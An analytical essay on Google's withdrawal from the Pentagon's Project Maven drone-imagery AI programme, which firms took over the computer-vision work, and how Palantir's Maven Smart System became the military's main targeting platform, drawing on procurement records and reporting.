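# Who Took Over Google's Project Maven Work, and Whether One Company's Refusal Changes Military AI

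## Google's Maven contract and what it means to make a difference

Project Maven, which began in April 2017, is a US Department of Defense programme that uses artificial intelligence to find objects of military interest in drone video and other imagery. Google supplied part of the software from September 2017 until March 2019, and left after its employees objected to the work. Other contractors took over the software work, and the data-analysis company Palantir built the platform through which most people now use Maven. American forces used that platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

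The question of whether Google's departure from Project Maven changed anything came back in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its limits on how the military could use its model Claude, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. For Google, the answer depends on the facts of the contract, which are sparse, and on what counts as a change.

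### The contract

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Maven on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He gave the team the narrow first task of automating part of the review of drone video in the campaign against ISIS. Drones were filming far more than analysts could watch, and some footage went unreviewed. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, told a conference that summer that the immediate focus was 38 classes of object. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reports that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

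Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed Cukor weekly for a year, describes a broader purpose than the public one. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her 2026 book, she writes that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects.

Google was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company that held the contract with the government and paid Google for part of the work. This arrangement kept Google's name out of the federal procurement records, as Jack Poulson of the research group Tech Inquiry told Marketplace (2020).

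Google's own figures for the deal differed. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff it was worth "only" $9 million. In September 2017, Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, had told colleagues that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over eighteen months. Her emails, published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), also said that as the programme grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took the $250 million to be revenue that Google hoped for, but Black's wording would fit a forecast of the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme just as well. On either reading, her team saw a small contract as a way into larger ones, and she called the Pentagon's fast-tracking of Google's cloud security certification "priceless".

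Google's work under the contract is harder to establish. The company told Conger and Cameron, whose *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* was the first report of the contract, that it provided programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning toolkit, for use on unclassified data and "for non-offensive uses only". That understates the work, which Poulson (2020), in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, describes as custom-built object tracking for drones. According to an internal timeline that The Intercept obtained, Google staff visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would test the product from the following June. The timeline also shows that they worked with the military on the user interface as well as on detection. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*,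 that Cukor wanted Google to provide both the algorithms and a display he imagined as a kind of "Google Earth for war".

No official record is available to check these accounts against. When a reporter for The Intercept (2019) filed a Freedom of Information Act request for documents on Google's part in Maven, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld them all. The public history therefore rests on leaked emails, company statements and Manson's interviews, many of them with people who built the programme and had reason to think well of it.

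After news of the contract broke in March 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned.

On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that the contract would run out in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She made the decision public a week later, on the day Google published its AI principles. In *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) wrote that Google would honour the existing contract and was working with its customer to fulfil it "in a way that works long-term for them".

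Google did not renew its Maven contract, though people often describe this as walking out. As Manson put it in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), "They didn't exactly drop out". The Pentagon had about nine months' notice, with Google still under contract throughout, so we should expect the exit to have caused less delay than a sudden withdrawal would have.

Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract was still a refusal, meaning a capable supplier's decision not to start or continue a piece of work. A refusal does not have to be permanent. By 2026, Google had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Fortune, 2026).

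### Three layers

More than one company could have taken over Google's Maven work, because a system like Maven has at least three layers and a different company can supply each. Work's memo divided the task in roughly this way: the team was to get algorithms, find the computing to run them, and fit the results into systems the military already used.

Google's engineers saw the vision models as the bottom layer of the job. Computer vision is software that finds and labels objects in images or video. To build it, people label many example images (this is a truck, this is a person), and a learning algorithm adjusts the software's internal numbers until its answers match theirs. *Machine Learning and the Platformization of the Military* (Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld, 2022) distinguishes the resulting model, which is the saved numbers and rules that make predictions about new images, from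 the toolkit developers use to make it, such as TensorFlow. By leaving, Google could withdraw its engineers and whatever they would have built next, but not TensorFlow, because it is open source.

A model also needs continued work after it is deployed. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, began badly. The software judged each video frame separately, so it would catch an object in one frame and miss it in the next, which made the labels flicker. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using it. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that even after a contractor had helped the analysts get some value from Maven, its detections were wrong more than half the time. A firm that supplies models at this stage is selling continued labour at least as much as a finished product, and the Pentagon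 had to find that labour elsewhere.

Maven also needed computing power. Training a vision model takes many graphics processors, and running one on military video takes servers, sometimes on networks cleared for secret data. Google was never essential for this. Conger and Cameron pointed out that in early 2018 Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services designed for secret information and Google did not, and according to Black's emails, Amazon's cloud division already had some of Maven's workloads. Google's refusal also did not fully cover computing. Kent Walker, the company's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote in an email obtained by The Intercept that an unnamed technology company would take over the image-recognition work and run some of it on ordinary Google Cloud servers.

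The third layer is the platform, the software through which soldiers and analysts see the results. At first Maven had no platform of its own, and users saw its detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone footage. Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, came later. It shows Maven's detections alongside other military data and supports targeting. When a vision model finds a vehicle in a live feed, the platform marks it on the user's screen with a yellow box. The user can select the vehicle, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Other parts of the Maven programme supply the models that make the detections, and CSIS distinguishes those models from the platform.

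The common claim that Palantir replaced Google is therefore only partly right. Palantir took on the display that Cukor had hoped to get from Google, but other firms took on the models.

### Four questions in one

The counterfactual impact of a refusal is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the company acted otherwise. Written out for some outcome *Y*, such as the date on which a working system reaches the field:

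impact = *Y*(what happened) − *Y*(what would have happened)

Only the first term is on record, and for Maven that record is incomplete. The second always has to be argued for, and most of the argument is about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one supplier declined it. If a substitute does exactly the same work, at the same time and price and to the same standard, the two terms are equal and the impact is zero, but substitutes rarely match that closely.

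Kraus closes with a version of the claim that Google's refusal changed nothing: American forces in Afghanistan used Google's software in spite of the protest, and two other large firms, Microsoft and Amazon, willingly stepped in afterwards. Both points are correct as history. But someone who says that a refusal made no difference could be answering any of four questions:

1. Does the capability exist at all?
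2. When does it arrive?
3. How good is it, and what does it cost?
4. Who supplies it, and on what terms?

The arrival of Microsoft and Amazon is strong evidence that Google could not have kept the Pentagon from getting its algorithms by leaving, and nobody seriously argues otherwise. It is weak evidence about whether Google's departure delayed the work. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, one member of the Maven team wrote that they would have been alive had the effort to put AI on drone feeds "not been delayed", and he blamed Google's resistance. He is right only if the protest caused a delay, Maven would otherwise have been running on that drone's video, and the software would have noticed what the crew missed. He was also defending his own programme. Still, the fact that the Pentagon found other suppliers does not refute his claim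 that Google's refusal mattered a great deal.

A company's refusal can affect the quality or cost of the work even if another company takes it over. According to Manson, Cukor regarded Google as the "global A team". If he was right, the Pentagon may have had to accept weaker models for a while or pay more for equally good ones. A new supplier may also agree to different terms, including which uses the contract permits and how much the public gets to know. Google's contract barred press releases unless both sides agreed to them, which helps explain why the first news report came six months after the award.

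### Compared with what?

The definition is incomplete because "had the company acted otherwise" doesn't specify which other action the company would have taken, and the answer can depend on that choice. An example is the situation in April 2019, just after Google's contract ended, when the Maven team was still using Google's algorithms but a different company was maintaining them.

Suppose first that Google had quietly renewed the contract. Its engineers would have kept improving their own models, and Google might have built the Google Earth for war that Cukor wanted. Compared with that outcome, the Pentagon lost whatever did not survive the handover, plus any advantage in skill that Google had over its successors. The effect could be small, but any effect would have been to delay or weaken Maven.

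Google could have made a conditional refusal, offering to renew the contract only if the Pentagon excluded certain uses, such as selecting strike targets with Google's detections. If the Pentagon had rejected that offer, Maven would have gone on much as it did after Google's outright refusal. If the Pentagon had accepted, Google would have secured a restriction that it gave up by leaving altogether.

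The last comparison is with a case in which Google never bid. Black's emails name Amazon as a competitor for the work, so another large firm would probably have started in the autumn of 2017 and, without a staff revolt, might have stayed. This comparison covers Google's eighteen months of work as well as its exit. The Pentagon kept using Google's models after the company left. If those models were better than what a rival would have built in the same time, Google's net effect was to help Maven, despite the protest. If they were no better, the change of supplier hindered the project with no benefit to offset it.

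Which of these comparisons is correct depends on the purpose. By the spring of 2018, Google's employees could no longer affect the bid, so the alternatives for them were renewing the contract with or without limits. A company deciding today whether to take its first military contract must also consider the last case, including the chance that it will build something useful, become unwilling to continue, and leave behind what it built.

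## Who took over the computer-vision work

Google had a successor lined up before its contract ended. In an early 2019 email, Kent Walker wrote that an unnamed company would take over the image-recognition work and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the company. The company would use Google Cloud only for "basic compute service", without Google's AI products. The Intercept noted that Walker did not specify what the company would run on Google's servers or how Google would get paid. A Google spokesperson would only repeat Walker's words.

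Besides letting its contract lapse, Google vetted its replacement, worked with the Pentagon on the transition and was ready to keep renting out servers for the project. The people running Maven knew who would take over Google's part of the work, even if the public did not.

Over the following year, reporters identified three possible successors. In March 2019 The Intercept's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump’s Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters Wins...* (2019) revealed that Anduril Industries, the defence start-up of the virtual-reality entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, had a Maven contract. Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019) dated the award to 2018 but said there were no specifics about the work. In December 2019 AI News (2019), crediting Business Insider, wrote that Palantir had taken up the contract Google dropped. A few weeks later The Information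 reported that Apple had bought Xnor.ai, a small company, and ended its work on Maven. Xnor.ai is the least well known of the three but the most likely to have inherited Google's models.

### Xnor.ai, Apple and Google's models

The evidence for this comes from Manson's 2026 book. According to Kraus's summary of her account, a company maintained Google's algorithms after the contract ended, until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Kraus does not name the company. Identifying it as Xnor.ai is a strong inference, since it would be wrong only if Apple had bought two Maven contractors at about the same time and withdrawn both from the project.

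The simplest reading is that Xnor.ai was also the vendor Google's ethics reviewers approved, but no source confirms it. GeekWire, relaying The Information's unnamed source, reported that Xnor.ai had worked on Maven with Clarifai, another image-recognition start-up. Clarifai could have been the company in Walker's email, with Xnor.ai as its partner, or Google could have approved a firm that later passed the maintenance on.

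Whoever the company was, it took on only part of Google's work. Maintaining an existing vision model means correcting its errors and retraining it as the footage changes. That is a smaller job than designing the next generation of models, and a start-up with the original model and the data can do it. Since Maven kept running Google's algorithms without Google, the Pentagon or its contractors must have had the right to use them and to let another firm work on them.

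Apple's decision was a second refusal, less than a year after Google's contract ended. It drew no public protest, and Apple gave no reason for it. GeekWire, which put the price of Xnor.ai at about $200 million, wrote that Apple almost certainly wanted the company's technology for recognising objects on small, low-powered devices, and that dropping military work would suit Apple's commercial focus and its concerns about security and privacy. Maven lost a supplier because Apple wanted the same engineers, which is a risk of replacing a very large company with a start-up and has little to do with anyone's views on drones.

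What happened to Google's models afterwards is unknown. Another contractor may have taken them over, or Maven may have retired them, since by early 2020 several other firms were being paid to build new ones.

### The contractor that stayed

Google had been a subcontractor to ECS Federal, Maven's prime contractor, so the Pentagon did not have to replace its main contractor when Google left. In *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*, Cornillie described ECS as Maven's primary support contractor since September 2017, the month Google won its share, and counted three research and development contracts that had brought the company more than $364 million.

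ECS has kept the position. In *The NGA Maven Program* (2026), it still calls itself the programme's "longstanding" prime integrator and lists computer vision for target detection among the things it supplies. An integrator gathers algorithms from many companies and universities and fits them into the systems the military uses. In another sheet, ECS says it has fielded "hundreds of operational algorithms" since Maven began. That is advertising, and the total covers radar images and social media as well as drone video, but it gives an idea of how ECS saw its suppliers. Google had been one of several sources of algorithms, and ECS could look for others without the Pentagon restarting the programme's contracting.

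The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) has the best official list of what followed. Between September 2018 and February 2020, the Maven team and the Army's contracting command made five awards. Three were contracts with ECS, codenamed KUBERA, PAVEMENT and BRONZE. One was a contract with MORSE Corporation, and one was a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University and a team of other academic institutions. The Inspector General's office blacked out all five descriptions before publication.

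Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, a former Google research scientist, had already worked out much of the redacted information. *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (Poulson, 2021) used federal spending data to trace KUBERA, PAVEMENT and another ECS contract, AVALANCHE. KUBERA began on 28 September 2018, less than four months after Greene told her staff that Google would not renew, and about six months before Google's contract ran out. ECS therefore had a new contract it could use to pay other firms while Google was still working on Maven. PAVEMENT, worth $142 million, followed in February 2020 and AVALANCHE in April 2020, just after the period that the Inspector General examined.

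BRONZE remains unidentified. In *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven*, Poulson (2022) compared the Inspector General's list with his own and matched KUBERA and PAVEMENT to contract numbers, but none of the ECS contracts he had linked to Maven went by the name BRONZE. He could add only a little about the other two awards, to MORSE and Carnegie Mellon. MORSE later had a separate Pentagon contract, Project Gargoyle, for low-altitude computer vision to help protect forces, which suggests the company's line of work but doesn't show what it did for Maven. Carnegie Mellon had lobbied for Maven in the second quarter of 2018, the same quarter in which Google announced that it would leave.

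### The subcontractors

To find out which companies ECS paid, Poulson used USASpending, a government website that lists payments to subcontractors with a short description of each. He looked for payments that mentioned Maven by name. In March 2021, for example, ECS committed $700,000 to the start-up Rebellion Defense for work on captured enemy material, and according to the description, the results should appear in a Maven display. ECS made that payment under KUBERA, so KUBERA was at least partly a Maven contract. Poulson used similar clues to tie PAVEMENT and AVALANCHE to the programme, then added up what each subcontractor had received under the three contracts.

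The table lists the companies that matter most for the vision work, with Palantir for comparison. Xnor.ai and Anduril are not on Poulson's list, so their rows are based on press reports.

| Firm | Task | Dates | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Vision models for drone video, in daylight and infrared, and for wide-area surveillance imagery | July 2019 to October 2020 | $31.6 million | Poulson |
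| Clarifai | Models for drone video and satellite images; facial recognition; a filter for captured and public material | August 2019 to March 2021 | $25.2 million | Poulson |
| Palantir | Software licences | December 2018 | $24.2 million | Poulson |
| Amazon Web Services | Models to detect and classify objects in drone video; Covid-19 forecasting | February to October 2020 | $19.2 million | Poulson |
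| Maxar | Algorithms for satellite and other high-altitude images | October 2019 to December 2020 | $11.7 million | Poulson |
| Scale AI | Tools for labelling drone video | March 2020 | $5.6 million | Poulson |
| CrowdAI | Models for satellite images; video of natural disasters | December 2018 to December 2019 | $3.7 million | Poulson |
| Northrop Grumman | Algorithms for drone video and wide-area imagery | January 2020 | $1.6 million | Poulson |
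| Rebellion Defense | Better labelling of radar images; processing of captured material | January to March 2021 | $1.3 million | Poulson |
| Xnor.ai | Work on Maven with Clarifai; probably upkeep of Google's models | Until early 2020 | Unknown | The Information; GeekWire |
| Anduril | Unknown | Contract won in 2018 | Unknown | Engadget |

Google had worked on drone video, and most of the recorded money for that work went to Microsoft, Clarifai and Amazon. Microsoft's part looks the most like Google's. ECS paid it to build models for ordinary drone footage and for wide-area imagery, which comes from cameras that film a whole town at once. One payment in October 2020 committed $12.4 million to "Model Development" for drone video. Its description mentions a stage of work called Sprint 3. Clarifai took part in a drone-video effort of the same name, so ECS seems to have had both companies working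 on the same problem at the same time.

Microsoft and Amazon received about $30 million and $20 million respectively under new ECS contracts. Data Center Dynamics reported that they "quietly took over" from Google, which is a fair summary of the effect, though no single contract changed hands. Neither company was new to Maven. According to Kraus, Cukor had enlisted Microsoft early in the programme, at about the same time as Google, and Amazon's cloud division was already handling some of Maven's computing while Google was there. When Google left, ECS and the Pentagon could give more work to companies they already knew.

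Microsoft, Clarifai and Amazon together received $76 million between July 2019 and March 2021, roughly five times the $15 million or so that Google's sales team had expected over eighteen months. Some of the $76 million paid for things Google had not been doing, such as satellite images and an Amazon system for forecasting needs during the pandemic, and the descriptions do not allow us to separate those amounts from the rest. Even so, the Pentagon did not lose interest in its vision work or scale it back after the protest. We don't know how much of the money replaced Google's work and how much was growth that would have come anyway, some of it probably to Google.

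Clarifai's share also extended the work into areas more sensitive than labelling vehicles. ECS paid the company for "Development of Facial Recognition" and for models that ran on classified networks. Poulson stressed that a single Maven subcontractor was analysing drone footage, satellite images and publicly available information while also building facial recognition. A change of supplier can alter what a programme is able to ask for, and Clarifai accepted a task that might well have caused another revolt at Google. It is impossible to know whether Google would have agreed to it if it had stayed.

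Scale AI and Rebellion Defense had supporting roles. Scale AI supplied a way to label objects in video by drawing boxes around them. Every company training a drone-video model needs such labels, as Google did, but supplying them isn't the same as building the model. Rebellion Defense, backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, came late and received little. Its radar work was meant to add colour to images from the MQ-9 drone so that they would be easier to label. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, wrote that the company's contributions to Maven had reportedly failed.

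Amazon also took on more of Maven's computing. In October 2019 ECS paid the company GATR to move Maven's software, including drone video, into Amazon's cloud for secret data, and a year later it was paying another firm to run Maven applications there. Walker had expected Google's successor to put some work on Google's servers. No public record shows whether that arrangement was still in place when the Amazon work began, or how much work it ever covered.

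Another company maintained Google's models during the roughly four months between the end of Google's contract and the first recorded payment to Microsoft. These dates reflect when ECS committed money, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the vision work paused. Judging how much time or quality was lost in the change requires other evidence.

### Did Palantir and Anduril take over?

In 2020, Poulson told Marketplace that Palantir and Anduril got most of the attention among technology companies working with the military, and that people wrongly assumed they also got most of the money. In his 2023 article, he called the idea that the two companies had "taken over" from Google on Maven "questionable", because public records did not make clear what Amazon and Microsoft were still doing on the project.

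He is right about the vision work, but his payment data from 2021 support this much better than the reason he gives, because they show what companies were hired to do in the two years after Google left. If nobody knows what Amazon and Microsoft were doing in 2023, they may have been doing a great deal or they may have left, and their leaving would strengthen Palantir's claim to have taken over.

There is almost no evidence that Anduril took over Google's work. The company won its contract in 2018, when Google was still working on Maven, and nobody has published a description of the task. Anduril made software called Lattice that also used machine learning, so it could have done something close to Google's work, but it could equally have done something else. The claim seems to come mostly from a headline that paired Google's departure with Anduril's arrival, helped by Luckey's fame.

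Palantir was involved in Maven before Google left. In December 2018, three months before Google's contract ended, ECS paid it $24.2 million for software licences. By then Cukor was already working with Palantir and others on a screen for viewing Maven's results. None of the payments Poulson found was for training models on drone video, which was the work Google's employees protested against. So AI News had the wrong company for that work when it said that Palantir took over Google's contract.

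The popular account is partly right. Palantir later won large Maven contracts of its own, and most users now mean its platform when they say "Maven." Palantir did take over the project, if that means becoming the supplier that its users consider most important. Poulson's objection holds against the claim that Palantir simply replaced Google, but it doesn't show that Palantir was a minor player.

Google's refusal might have mattered more if Palantir had been the only replacement, because the Pentagon would then have depended on one willing company and another refusal could have hurt it badly. For the models, however, it could draw on Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and a number of smaller firms. When Apple took Xnor.ai out of the programme, others were already under contract for similar work.

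### Gaps in the procurement records

This account relies on records with large gaps. The most telling is the absence of Google itself, although the Pentagon had confirmed its role to the New York Times. This may be partly because Google joined a year before KUBERA began, so its subcontract must have started under an earlier ECS contract than the ones Poulson traced. He suggested that Google might have worked through Carahsoft, a reseller that handles Google's products among many others. ECS did pay Carahsoft for an object-detection algorithm, among other things, but the payments run from May 2020 to May 2021, long after Google had supposedly left. Nobody has established whose algorithm it was.

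The records omit Google, so they may omit other companies. Xnor.ai is also missing, perhaps because it was working under Clarifai. Prime contractors report what they pay their own subcontractors, but the records don't show what those subcontractors pay other companies. A list of ECS's suppliers would also leave out a firm with its own direct contract, as Anduril may have had. The amounts in the table are therefore minimums, and a company's absence from Poulson's list is weak evidence that it did no Maven work.

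Some of the recorded payments have descriptions too vague to identify the work. ECS paid five companies to "examine data and develop algorithms", without specifying which data or for what purpose. Readers cannot tell from any of the descriptions Poulson published whether a new model replaced one of Google's, ran alongside it or was never used outside the laboratory. ECS, Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and Palantir did not answer his questions about the scope of their work. His list also stops in the spring of 2021, so he could not tell two years later whether Microsoft and Amazon were still involved.

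The Pentagon has other documents that would settle much of this, but Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Some of the knowledge may never have been written down. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Maven team had monitored its contractors closely but had not formally documented how, and warned that lessons could be lost as staff moved on. The team supplied the documentation after evaluators raised the issue in October 2021, more than two years after Google left.

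About three years after his 2021 report, Poulson found that the government had deleted the public entries for PAVEMENT and for a $52.25 million ECS contract to gather public and commercial data on an Army network. According to *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, a defence official replied to him after ten days, citing two rules in the federal procurement regulations. One allows agencies to withhold contract data that is classified or would compromise national security, and the other covers agencies that the regulations do not bind. The Pentagon would not tell him which exempt agency it meant, or whether national security was the reason for the deletions.

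Under a contract called PAVEMENT, ECS paid Microsoft $12.4 million to develop drone-video models, the closest match on record to the work Google gave up. The entries showing that payment have since been deleted, so anyone who wants to check it has to use the copies Tech Inquiry kept.

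## How Palantir came to supply Maven's main platform

Drew Cukor first visited Palantir in about 2009, eight years before Maven began. A more junior Marine had sent the company some of Cukor's papers on getting more out of military data, and Palantir was already building software for much the same purpose. In 2011 Cukor helped bring that software to American forces in Afghanistan, where Kraus reports that it had 250 users within eight weeks. The software combined records from different sources, and once showed that American troops had raided the same location at least 20 times.

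Other parts of the Pentagon liked Palantir much less. The company sued the Army in 2016 to win a place for its data software. The suit brought it contracts but also a lot of resentment, and by June 2018 its military business seemed to be winding down. That month, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract, and Cukor lost the company he had counted on for Maven's display.

### A pilot during Google's last months

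Manson told Hendrix that Palantir had no part in Maven at the start. After Google's decision, Cukor called Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and flew out to make his pitch. He wanted a single screen that would show a military operator all the intelligence feeds together. Palantir hesitated because it did not want to make a fancy interface and leave the data analysis to others. Cukor persuaded the company, and it built a pilot over six months in competition with several rivals. According to Kraus, Cukor also worked with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory on the display in 2018. Some competitors dropped out, and Palantir's prototype largely won.

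If the pilot began that summer, it would have ended around December 2018, when ECS bought $24.2 million of Palantir licences. Google's contract still had three months to run. Palantir therefore joined after Google had decided to leave but before it left, which is why some accounts date its arrival before Google's exit and others after.

People who worked on Maven disagree about how open the competition was. Manson thinks Cukor always expected Palantir to win, and she established that he spent hours at its offices on Friday nights. Some colleagues accused him of favouring the company, which he denies, and as far as she knows no investigation upheld the charge. Sankar and Hart, in *AI is a tool for the American worker, not his replacement*, describe a wider range of complaints, including an anonymous letter alleging that Cukor kept bags of government money at home. By their account, an Army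 officer who investigated found only that Cukor had not properly enforced rank. Both work for Palantir, so they are not neutral, but their account agrees with Manson's on the outcome. Cukor could still have favoured Palantir without being dishonest, and the other displays may have had less of a chance than the number of competitors suggests.

### The "Tron" report

Palantir's role became public in December 2019, when Business Insider reported that the company was helping the Pentagon build AI to analyse drone video. Its source, an unnamed person familiar with the project, said Palantir staff called the work "Tron", after the 1982 film. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) repeated the report under a headline calling Maven "too unethical for Google". Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, would not confirm it. "If this were true, I'd be very proud," he said, in an interview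 excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp defends his company’s relationship with government agencies*. The next month, Shyam Sankar, then Palantir's president, told a staff meeting that Maven was as urgent as the wartime race to build a nuclear weapon, according to two people cited in Business Insider's *Is Developing AI Targeting Capabilities For Drones 'This Generation's Manhattan Project'?* (2020).

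The "Tron" source's description does not fit the payment records, which show Palantir selling software licences, not vision models. Palantir may have done vision work that the records omit, but the source was more likely loosely describing a platform where people watch drone video analysed by other companies' models. The Next Web exaggerated further, describing Maven as a system to "deploy and monitor autonomous drones", which would be a very different project.

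### From subcontractor to program of record

Palantir began as one of ECS's many subcontractors. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, found that Palantir later rose to co-prime contractor alongside ECS as it became the main supplier of Maven's interface and workflow software. Palantir also had its own $91.2 million contract, which ran from 29 September 2020 to the end of November 2022. Manson's sources told her that the company earned little from Maven at first and mainly gained a stronger foothold in the department.

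In May 2023 the Pentagon published a notice justifying a further $13 million purchase from Palantir without competition, saying that no competing system met the requirement. Poulson reported the next day that the notice also revealed the product's name, the Maven Smart System.

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. The contract would extend the platform from a limited group of operators to thousands of users in the Joint Staff and five combatant commands, according to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). Combatant commands are the headquarters that run American operations in a region such as the Middle East or a field such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven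 Smart System transition* (2026). Both figures are limits on what the Pentagon may order, so they overstate what it had paid. NATO bought its own version in the spring of 2025, and by that October, Manson writes, ten of its members were seeking to use the system for their own forces.

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the department to make Palantir's Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. Reuters first reported the order, in a story Free Malaysia Today published as *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). A program of record has its own continuing line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said this put the system in "as permanent a position as a program can get", in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s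 new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

Part of Maven had already become a program of record in 2023, when it moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. Feinberg's order specifically concerned Palantir's platform and transferred its management to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

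By then every combatant command was using the platform (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). Probasco told DefenseScoop that it had spread because people liked it and the programme had so little structure. She doubted that it would have grown as fast if it had become a program of record earlier. The war with Iran also brought in many users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September.

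### From a detection to a strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked beside a road. The image enters the Maven Smart System through one of its data feeds. Manson put the number of feeds at about 179 (Bateman and Manson). Others carry drone video, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly units, and the platform combines them on one map. A vision model, probably from another company, flags the launcher, and an analyst checks the image.

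Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the next steps in a public demonstration in March 2026. With three mouse clicks, he turned an object on the map into a formal detection and sent it into a workflow, a digital queue in which each person completes a task and passes the case on. In the launcher's case, soldiers would confirm what and where it is, decide whether they may lawfully strike it, and rank it against other targets. The software proposes courses of action based on the aircraft and weapons available, and an officer picks one. The request then goes up the chain of command to a commander for approval, and then to the unit that will fire. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and store their findings in the same system.

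Palantir changed how information moves between these steps, all of which already existed. According to Probasco, Army units that coordinate artillery and air strikes previously had no easy access to satellite images and had to seek permission and match weapons to targets by hand. Stanley said that commanders had been watching eight or nine separate systems. In September 2026 he said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

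Stanley has also argued that Maven's early vision models disappointed mainly because the military lacked such a platform. He told Palantir's AI conference, in remarks reported by Pirate Wires, that the team had assumed AI would work once soldiers had it. The models could detect cars and people, but the military was making its decisions with whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper, chat and email, which had no place for the detections. Stanley was speaking at the supplier's own event, and he understated the problems with the early models, whose detections were wrong more often than right. But his point about workflow helps explain why the platform came to matter more to users than any one model, since even a correct detection is of little use if it reaches a commander too late.

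The platform also changes how much of the work people do. Manson told Hendrix that the soldiers she observed in 2023 and 2024 had a decision process that involved a human at six points. With the Maven Smart System, computers replaced the human at three of them, and at one the human became a supervisor. A person still made the final decision to strike, and Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with the company in May 2026 that parts of its software can now automate almost everything around that approval. Once an operator approves the target, the system connects the sensor to the weapon. One officer told Manson he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." How much judgment the approval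 involves will depend on the time and information the operator has.

### Exercises, Ukraine and Iran

Palantir and the Army worked out most of this process in exercises. In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, which the Army keeps ready to deploy at short notice, began testing whether the platform could help directly with targeting. Its Scarlet Dragon exercises started with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles, and Palantir engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them and collect complaints. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's benefit, because one cell was working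 in an exercise and the other in a war, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would explain why commanders wanted it.

The corps took the platform to Europe when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The vision models did badly at first because nobody had trained them for snow or tanks. Manson told Bateman that the Americans gathered more satellite images, retrained the models overnight and rang Microsoft and Amazon to demand better ones. By May the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid the word "target" and the implication that the United States was fighting Russia. These often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. On some days the corps sent 70 with Maven's help, and on its busiest day 267. These figures count possible targets, so we cannot tell from them how many the Ukrainians struck or would have found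 for themselves.

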